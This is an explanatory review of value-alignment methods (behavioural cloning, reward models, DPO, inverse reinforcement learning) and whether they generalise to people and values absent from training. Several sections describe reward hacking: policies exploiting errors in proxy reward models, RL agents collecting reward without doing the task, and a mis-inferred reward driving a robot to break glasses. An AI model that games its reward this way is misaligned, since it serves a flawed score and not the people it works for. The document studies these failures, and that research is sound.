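# Do value-alignment methods generalise to human values not seen in training?

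## What would it mean to generalise to unseen values?

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act in accordance with what people value. Engineers usually either have the system learn an explicit estimate of what people value and act on it, or have it imitate how people behave. Either way, the system learns from particular people in particular circumstances and is then used with others. A method generalises to unseen values if it still works for people, groups or values that were absent from its training.

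A value is a standard that guides choices, such as honesty, fairness or thrift. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who added that values show most clearly under challenge. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist who developed a widely used theory of ten basic personal values, observes that almost any action bears on several values, so people are guided by the trade-off among them. Each person also ranks values differently. A value system is the set of values that a person or group holds and the weight they give to each.

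*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines an alignment function for each value, which scores every option by how well it serves that value. A value system then combines the scores, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. In the paper's running example, a driver chooses between two routes. The road through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability gets 2(−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 for the centre and 2(−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 for the highway, and so takes the highway, although it is slower. If the weight on efficiency rises from two to three, the totals become −7.4 and −7.5, and the driver goes through the centre. The choice changes because the weights change, while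 the roads and the meaning of both values stay the same.

### A robot in a new home

Suppose a company trains a household robot in twenty homes and sells it to a twenty-first. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do. In imitation learning, the company trains the policy to reproduce how the residents of the twenty homes put things away. Alternatively, the company can train a value estimator, a function that scores outcomes (here, a tidied kitchen) by how well they fit the residents' values, and use a policy that chooses actions to achieve high-scoring outcomes. For chatbots, the most common value estimator is a reward model, which scores responses.

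Robotics researchers already work on versions of this problem. *TidyBot* (2023) notes that where objects should go depends on cultural norms and the individual. It uses a language model to turn a few examples from one person (yellow shirts in the drawer, dark purple shirts in the closet) into a rule about light and dark clothes. Some of what a robot must learn is closer to ethics than to tidiness. *EgoAsk* (2026) points out that ownership limits what a robot may do with a person's belongings.

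Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, ran a test similar to the twenty-first home example. They had 72 online workers each arrange household objects six times in simulated environments such as pantries, fridges and dressers. The software was given five of a person's arrangements and had to place objects in the sixth. The best method, built on a general language model with no training on this dataset, put 59% of the objects where the person had put them. Another method, which was trained on the dataset, scored 37% for new people in familiar environments and 31% when the kind of environment was also new. Where people put household objects is a limited proxy for values such as fairness, but the drop from 37% to 31% illustrates that new people and new environments are separate difficulties, which a single score for "generalisation"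 can mix.

### Four things that can be new

At least four things can differ between training and use.

| New at test time | In the robot's case |
|---|---|
| The situation | The freezer fails in one of the twenty training homes, and the robot must decide which food to save |
| The person | A stranger buys the robot, and happens to want much what the residents of one training home wanted |
| The weights on familiar values | The new owners care about thrift and hygiene, as the training homes did, but put thrift far ahead |
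| The value | The new owners keep a kosher kitchen, with separate pans for meat and milk, and no training home did |

Any useful system has to handle new situations, which is difficult because people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour ever reveals. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the "value generalization problem". For example, someone may value not having a scorpion in the bedroom but never have had occasion to show it. In this problem, the person and their values stay fixed, and only the outcome is new. A good deal of work with "human values" in the title tests this kind of novelty. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), for instance, measures how well agents apply learned values in new contexts, but not how well the same agents would handle another person's values.

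*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) draws the standard distinction between intra-user generalisation, which means predicting new choices by the people who gave the training data, and inter-user generalisation, which means predicting the choices of anyone in the population. The second is harder, but new people don't necessarily have different values. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits its raters into equal groups of seen and unseen people. One of its datasets, of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, has only 40 raters after filtering, so each group has 20. If those 40 people judge summaries in much the same way, success on the unseen group is little evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar values.

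New weights are what most of the recent work on personalised language models studies. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give the typical case: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour pull against one another, and users want different trade-offs. The usual model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a list of scores φ(*x*, *y*) on criteria that all users share, known as reward features, and gives each user *h* a list of weights **w**ₕ. The user's reward is the weighted sum,

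*r*ₕ(*x*, *y*) = ⟨φ(*x*, *y*), **w**ₕ⟩.

For a new user, the features stay frozen and the system estimates only the weights. *LoRe* (2025) does this for what it calls "completely new users with unseen preferences". *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) does the same with a faster way of finding the weights.

In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues simulate users who each like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. That makes 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users, of whom the researchers held out 500 for testing. A held-out user may well combine likes and dislikes in a way that no training rater did, but the criteria themselves are not new, because all users share the same 13.

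This scheme fails in the kosher kitchen. If the learned features measure tidiness, thrift and hygiene, no choice of weights can represent the rule that the milk pan and the meat pan stay apart. The features may also be too coarse for values that the training homes did hold. If all twenty homes care about hygiene exactly as much as about thrift, the method can learn a combined feature from their choices, but not the two separately. Kang (2026) proves a general result of this sort in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*: the fastest rates of learning are attainable if and only if users' weights vary along every direction that could change which answer is best. The theorem covers a fixed set of users who all give feedback, and a new user's values are presumably no easier to learn.

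Tests on a value that played no part in training are rarer, and the label "unseen" needs checking each time. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (2022) reports a test on "unseen values" that held out three randomly chosen categories of sexism and kept the other categories in training. The best model reached 58% accuracy, against 33% for a large language model given a few examples, and performance fell overall compared with the main test. The held-out categories seem more like new topics under the same value, disapproval of sexism, than like new values. *MetaAligner* (2024) takes a model trained to improve responses on four objectives (instruction following, helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness) and adds six more by name at test time, including "Fair", "Factual" and "Length". The seven-billion-parameter version improved on the original responses by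 an average of 14.25% on the six, although gains on the trained objectives were generally larger. However, "Factual" is close to "Truthful", and "Length" is hardly a value. "Fair" is the most interesting of them, but the word will have appeared many times in the underlying language model's original training text, so a model can already have learned about a value that its alignment training left out.

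Conversely, a familiar name can cover an unfamiliar value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the relevant values have been listed beforehand and that everyone understands them alike, though they concede that the second assumption can fail. For example, one group may take fairness to mean balanced give and take, while another takes it to mean an equal share of the work. If a system has learned one meaning and assumes that people differ only in how much weight they give fairness, it will misunderstand a newcomer who holds the other meaning, and nothing will reveal the error.

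### Why a newcomer's values cannot come from nowhere

Suppose that either Ana or Ben will buy the robot. Ana wants leftovers thrown away on the day they expire, and Ben wants them kept. Neither lived in any of the training homes, so the training data are the same whichever of them buys it. If the robot has no information about its new owner, it must behave the same way for both. Say it throws the leftovers out with probability *p*. It then does what Ana wants with probability *p* and what Ben wants with probability 1 − *p*, so the average over the two is one half, whatever *p* is. A larger network or more data from the twenty homes won't change that average. The same limit applies however the robot learned, whether by estimating values or by imitation.

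Barreto and colleagues make the same point about a population. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, a system that cannot tell users apart can either always give the majority's answer, which fails 49% of users every time, or pick answers in proportion to their popularity, which fails every user about half the time. They also show that a system that learns who the user is before choosing can do at least as well on average as one that must choose without knowing, and does better when users disagree.

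Training data can lose information even about the people who supplied it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no method can recover the average reward of a mixed group from anonymous choices. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a language model on pairwise choices, leads the model to produce medium ones.

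Real strangers do not have arbitrary values. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not find a scorpion in the bedroom, because nearly everyone values health and bodily integrity. This overlap is why systems often do well with people they know nothing about. It is a reason to expect generalisation on widely shared values, but no guarantee of it on contested ones. It also makes results harder to interpret, because a system may score well on average with strangers just because people agree, without adapting to any of them.

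A fair test of transfer therefore gives the system some information about the new values. This may be a description, as when *MetaAligner* names an objective in the prompt, or a few choices made by the person who holds those values, like the five earlier arrangements in the tidying study. Researchers call transfer zero-shot when a system succeeds on a held-out value system with no examples from it, and few-shot when it has a few. A zero-shot test can still include a description of the values, which greatly changes what success means.

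Liu and colleagues instead measure how training a model on one value changes its treatment of other values, an effect called cross-value transfer. They trained a separate model on each of 49 values and tested each model on a list of 66. The argument about Ana and Ben does not apply here, because the experimenters define every value in advance and the model does not have to guess a stranger's wishes. For the same reason, a favourable result would not show that the model can serve Ana.

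### Who is outside the training set

This matters in practice because the raters who supply training data are always few compared with the public. Several personalisation methods rely on PRISM, a dataset of conversations. *One Adapts to Any* had 1,287 usable participants from it, with about six dialogues each. Collecting more examples from the same raters does not make up for having too few raters. In Barreto and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the error for the wider population stops shrinking once the number of raters is fixed, however many examples each provides. For a given budget, the bound is tightest when every example comes from a new rater.

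Developers also train on written principles. Liu and colleagues observe that leading companies make the important choices in such documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, largely through internal philosophical discussion. A document can name values that no rater expressed, but its list is also finite, and its writers decide what each value means. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should therefore ask whether any system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up for it. A model can fully satisfy its raters and its written principles and still fail a household that had no part in either.

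## How do estimating values and imitating behaviour differ?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the third main way to train a system on human values, alongside imitation learning and explicit value estimation. It learns from the same choices as a reward model, but adjusts the policy directly and leaves the score implicit in the policy. Each method has its own training objective, which is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Most of the arguments for and against the methods follow from these objectives.

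### Copying what people do

Imitation starts from a record of demonstrations, which pairs each situation with the action a person took in it. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats this record as an ordinary prediction problem. In its most basic form, described in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the engineer picks the policy that disagrees with the demonstrator at the fewest recorded steps. In practice, engineers often use the logarithmic loss instead. If π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, the loss at each step is −log π(*a* | *s*) for the action the person took. The loss is 0.11 if the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave it 0.1.

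Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning for language models. The situation is the prompt *x* plus the example response up to that point, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). For an example response *y* with *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

averaged over all the examples. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that every token carries the same weight, whether it belongs to an action that the system will carry out or to filler in its reasoning. So if an example response politely declines to reveal a colleague's salary, the polite phrases count as much, token for token, as the refusal.

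A policy that minimises an imitation loss reproduces how often people do things as well as what they do. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A perfect imitator of the public would assert it half the time. Developers avoid this by fine-tuning on responses they consider good, so the choice of examples already reflects somebody's values.

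The loss in behavioural cloning doesn't include the demonstrator's reasons. A resident may keep the scissors on a high shelf to protect a child or because the drawer is full, but the cloned policy is the same either way. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, also note that people struggle to demonstrate values that consist in not doing something. For example, if a housekeeper never reads the owner's letters, the demonstrations contain nothing about letters for the policy to imitate.

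### How small errors grow

The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning appears in tasks with many steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in the kinds of situation the demonstrator met. A mistake can take the policy into a situation the demonstrator never met, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to err again. In the worst case, a mistake at step *t* of a *T*-step task leads to mistakes at all the remaining *T* − *t* steps. Adding these up over every *t* gives a total that grows with the square of the task's length, with a bound of *T*²ε. For a hundred steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is a hundred mistakes, compared with an average of one if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

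Suppose the household robot leaves a glass half over the edge of the worktop. No resident ever did that, so no demonstration shows what to do next. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the squared growth as an inability to recover after a mistake.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains with these answers added to its data. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to *T*, provided the expert could recover quickly from a single mistake. They tested DAgger on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* Language models have a close equivalent called on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on text the student model wrote.

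In later theory, cloning looks better under some conditions and worse under others. Foster and colleagues prove that with the logarithmic loss, the shortfall need not grow with the length of the task. This holds if the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, and if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this. However, the theory treats the demonstrator's behaviour, including its mistakes, as the standard to match.

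In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that should match a clean expert but sees only a noisy one. Once the noise rate exceeds roughly one over the number of steps, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows exponentially with the task's length. A learner that can query the noisy expert about situations it has reached itself needs far fewer. People's behaviour is a noisy demonstration of their values (someone who cares about honesty still sometimes lies), so the noisy case seems more relevant to value alignment than the clean one.

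Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are continuous quantities rather than tokens. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the errors of a simple policy trained to copy demonstrations can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can reduce the problem. The result also covers methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations but get no further contact with the environment, so learning a reward does not by itself prevent errors from compounding.

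All of this concerns new situations in which people's values are the same as in training. DAgger would help the robot do in its twenty-first home what the first twenty households would have done there. The robot would have to ask the new owners to learn what they want.

### Scoring outcomes, then optimising the score

Reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs this backwards: it takes behaviour as given and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains their procedure for recorded behaviour:

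1. Write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the pavement, and start with a randomly generated policy for comparison.
2. Find the weights that make the demonstrated behaviour outscore the comparison policies by as much as possible.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
4. Add that policy to the comparison set and return to step 2.

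Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning needs a further rule for choosing among them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes one version as the most popular. It assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions but do not always choose the best one.

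Reward models for chatbots start from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt *x* and two responses, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to scores:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / [exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂)] = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. If *y*⁺ is the response that the rater chose and *y*⁻ the one that the rater rejected, training minimises −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)) over the whole dataset. The network is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number.

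Engineers then train a policy π to make

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

as large as possible. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π₀, and β sets the price of moving. As Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard pipeline, the reference is itself the product of SFT. A chatbot trained in this way therefore begins as an imitator, and the reward model then pulls it a limited distance away.

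Ng and Russell made the classic case for estimating a reward. They call the reward function, rather than the policy, the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task (quoted in The Gradient). For the household robot, a policy for tidying the kitchen has to specify a movement for every arrangement of cupboards and crockery, while the reward might need only a few terms, such as clean surfaces and unbroken plates. If the owner moves a shelf, many of the movements become wrong, but the reward stays the same and the robot can use it to plan new ones. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same argument about slight changes to an environment.

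An agent that optimises a reward can also achieve better results than the demonstrator, because the reward scores outcomes the demonstrator never reached. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) observes that an imitator, by contrast, should mostly act as its mentor would.

But this argument is about transfer from one environment to another. The survey says that a second agent can use a learned reward unchanged if it shares the first agent's environment and goals, and that the reward is still a useful starting point if these differ mildly. No one in this exchange claimed that a reward learned from one household would suit another with different goals. The classic case therefore supports estimating values when the situation is new, but it needs further argument to cover new values.

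### When the score is wrong

An estimator's score is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy trained to raise the score will also exploit its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so that the true score was always available. The researchers trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's choices, then optimised a policy against the proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting point.

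How far a policy can safely be optimised against a proxy depends on how much preference data the proxy was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the gain in true reward grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Under such a law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, because the logarithm only doubles. The gold model in these studies represents one fixed set of preferences, so the studies show how a proxy fails the values it was trained on. The values of people not represented in training can only add to the mismatch.

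Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an RL policy close to an imitator protects less than it seems to. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible imitator has to give some probability to actions that its demonstrators would never take, because it lacks the evidence to exclude them. Optimisation can then select those actions while keeping the KL divergence small. They prove this for an idealised imitator. When they fine-tuned a real language model, they found a milder version, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

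The main argument for pure imitation is that an imitator has no score to exploit. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning agents tend to find bizarre ways of collecting reward without doing the task, and that demonstrations are a more natural way to convey nuanced preferences. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who gained it would accept humanity's extinction, so a system that took control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation.

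The same two researchers had earlier given a formal version in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and assigns the remaining probability to asking the demonstrator for help. They prove an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

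These assurances depend on who gave the demonstrations. If none of twenty households would poison a guest, a good imitator of them won't either. But it may still mix up the milk and meat pans in a kosher kitchen, because all twenty households would have done so.

### A score kept inside the policy

DPO rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward *r*, the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

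π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy takes the reference model and multiplies up the responses with high reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

*Z*(*x*) is expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)], which measures how much likelier the trained model makes a response than the reference model does. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss,

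−log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ).

Engineers can minimise this on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

DPO differs from imitation, though the two are easy to confuse because DPO trains one network on a fixed dataset. SFT on the preferred responses would only raise their probability. DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected responses, and it updates most strongly on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

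Imitation and DPO also lead to different policies. Suppose raters prefer one response to another nine times out of ten, and the reference model produces the two equally often. A policy that imitated the raters' choices would produce them at odds of nine to one. With enough data, DPO gives odds of 9^(1/β) to one, which is 81 to one if β is 0.5 and more than three billion to one if β is 0.1. The two methods agree only when β is one, and at low β DPO is clearly maximising a score.

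*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods over-optimise, as methods with a separate reward model do. The researchers used GPT-4's verdicts as a substitute for the true reward, and the formula from earlier work on separate reward models fitted their results.

Comparing DPO with an explicit reward model helps isolate what a separate score contributes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an explicit reward model and an implicit one, such as DPO trains, can share the same starting model, data and loss. The explicit model computes its score as a weighted sum of the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit model computes it from the probabilities of the response's individual tokens. This difference alone changes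 how they generalise, and the implicit model depends more on exact wording.

### Three rotas and a new user

Suppose a company trains a system to choose work rotas. Each rota is scored on fairness (how evenly it shares out the night shifts) and output (how much work gets done). A user's reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, the form that *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses. All the training users give fairness a weight of 0.8 and output 0.2. The held-out user gives fairness 0.2 and output 0.8.

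| Rota | Fairness | Output | Worth to training users | Worth to the held-out user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The training users choose A over B and A over C, but they never have to choose between B and C. Then one week two people are on leave, which makes A impossible.

An estimator can infer what the training users would want in a choice no one demonstrated. C has 0.2 less fairness than A but 0.5 more output, so anyone who prefers A must weight fairness at least two and a half times as heavily as output. Anyone with such weights also prefers C to B, so the estimator ranks C above B. The cloning loss has no term for that choice, so a plain imitator picks C over B only if its network happens to extrapolate that way.

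For the held-out user, all three rotas are now possible. The fixed estimator picks A because it has the highest score under the weights it learned. The plain imitator also picks A, because everyone in its data did. But A is the worst of the three for this user, worth 0.34 against 0.78 for B. More data from the same training users would only reinforce both systems' choice of A.

If the company keeps the two features and refits the weights to the new user, the estimator picks B, provided it has the right evidence. If the user chooses B over A, that shows only that their weight on fairness is below about 0.54 (the two weights add up to one), and C is the best rota for anyone between 0.33 and 0.54. If they choose B over C, their weight is below 0.33, so B is the best rota for them.

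Suppose a third user cares about privacy, and rota C has two versions, one of which prints everybody's medical reasons for absence on the noticeboard. Both versions score (0.7, 0.7), so they come out equal under every possible pair of weights, however many choices this user makes. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that when resources are limited, optimising only some of the things a person cares about can, in plausible settings, be arbitrarily bad for the rest. If printing the medical reasons made shifts slightly easier to swap, and so raised output a little, the estimator would always score that version higher.

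The imitator might do better here. If no training user ever printed medical reasons, a good imitator won't either, even though nobody listed privacy as a value. This protects only values that the training users happened to respect.

### Does a new user need an estimator?

The comparison so far has been unfair to imitation, because only the refitted estimator was given the new user's choices. An imitator can use them too if its policy is trained to take a few examples of a user's past choices as part of its input. *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) describes a precedent called one-shot imitation learning, in which a policy receives a single demonstration of a new task and then carries out the task. That work dealt with new tasks and did not involve users' values, but the same design could be applied to the rota problem. If some training users favoured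 fairness and others favoured output, the policy could learn that people who pick B over C want high-output rotas. It would then give the new user B without computing any scores.

It could not learn this from the training users in the example, because they all have the same weights, and a policy that ignores the examples of past choices therefore has just as low a loss as one that uses them. The estimator also needs training users who disagree. It could not learn fairness and output separately from users who all weight them alike, as with hygiene and thrift in the twenty homes. This weakness does not show in the example because fairness and output are supplied in advance.

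For a single choice, a value estimator and an imitator can be the same model. An imitator might score each option by a weighted sum of its features and choose it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Cloning then minimises the negative log probability of the option the person picked, and with two options this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. The trained model can be called either a policy or a value estimator. The methods differ in longer tasks, where an estimator can plan towards outcomes that nobody demonstrated and can also exploit errors in its own score.

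Separating the criteria people share from the weights each person gives them may therefore help a method generalise to unseen values more than estimating values does. A plain reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices doesn't make this separation, but a policy that takes a user's past choices as input can. Comparing a personalised reward model with an imitator that has no information about the user would mostly measure how much that information helps.

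## Can unseen values be inferred from what people do and say?

A system that refits its weights to a new user infers what the user wants from their choices. This inference may be wrong because people with different values can make the same choices, and because people make mistakes. Collecting more choices does not always help with either problem.

### One behaviour, many rewards

That many rewards fit the same behaviour is a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, but some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best actions as they were. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a larger harmless family, potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each situation *s*, and let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. In the notation of *Invariance in Policy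 Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), if action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, the new reward is

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Over a whole task, the agent gains the number for each situation on arriving and loses it on leaving, so only the number for the starting situation remains. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In a kitchen, Φ could measure closeness to the sink. Someone who watches a resident walk over and wash up can't tell whether the resident also likes getting nearer to the sink or only wants clean plates. This uncertainty doesn't matter, because a robot would do the same thing under either reward.

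Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly what stays ambiguous about a person's reward under the usual models of how people choose. One of these is the Boltzmann-rational model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to any number. If people choose this way, the inferred reward ranks every policy correctly, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. If people always choose the best action, the observer learns less, because their choices never show which mistakes would be worse than others.

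A false reward can fit the behaviour seen in one environment and cause trouble when the environment changes. Suppose a resident carries glasses on a tray and drops it one time in ten. An intact delivery is worth 1 to them and a broken one −4, so a trip is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. From the resident's behaviour alone, an observer can't rule out that an intact delivery is worth −100 and a broken one 905, because −90 + 90.5 is also 0.5. In a home with a slightly more slippery floor, where 11% of trays fall, the true average drops to 0.45 but the false one rises to 10.55, so a robot with the false reward would carry trays in order to break glasses.

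Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the new environment works differently at all, or has a different discount factor, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as the proof's distance measure allows. This is a worst case, but it qualifies Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is the most transferable definition of a task. Observing the same person in several environments reduces the ambiguity. So does common sense, which rules out valuing a broken glass at 905. But the observer doesn't get this common sense from the resident's behaviour, and may not have any that applies to an unfamiliar value.

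### Separating wants from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person using a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy, π = *p*(*R*), and must infer both *R* and *p* from it.

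In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. The table applies their constructions to this hand.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win money | Sensibly, going by the cards, which favour her |
| To flatter Bob by letting him win | Sensibly, going by his confidence, which suggests four tens |
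| To flatter Bob by letting him win | Going by the cards, but always picking what serves her aims worst |
| Nothing | She would call whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does in every situation | She takes whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

All five explanations fit Alice's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward, as in the case where Alice wants nothing. If a system acts on a reward function that fits the behaviour, it could incur a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

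They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation can help, including listening to what the person says. If Alice says that she wants to win, her statement is one more piece of behaviour, and taking it as sincere is an assumption about her planner. People's reports about their own values are also unstable and can change with the order of the questions.

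Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The absurd pairs, such as the one where Alice wants nothing, need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. They are therefore close to the simplest possible.
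3. Reversing both the reward and the planner costs almost nothing, so "wants Bob to win and chooses badly" is about as simple as "wants money and chooses well".
4. A pair that people would find reasonable has to describe human biases in detail, which makes it longer.

The last of these is a conjecture with supporting arguments. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of human planning would need to include such facts. It would also need to favour some people's judgements over others', since Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answers.

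This is more of a problem for value estimation than for imitation, because an imitator copies Alice's policy, mistakes included, without having to infer what she wants. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable for prediction. The difference between them still matters for a system meant to help Alice, which would have to do opposite things depending on whether she wants the money.

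### Modest assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a minimal set of them would let a system infer the rest from enough data.

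Later theorems show what can be inferred under particular assumptions. Skalse and Abate assume that people sometimes take every available action, but take the best one most often in each situation. They prove that a method based on the Boltzmann model then finds a reward with the right best policy for that environment, even if the model is wrong about the person's other mistakes. Ranking all the policies correctly requires a much stronger assumption, that the model is wrong about nothing except how noisy the person's choices are. Even the weaker assumption fails where people are predictably wrong. For example, if someone trying to give up smoking lights a cigarette most evenings, the method produces a reward that favours smoking.

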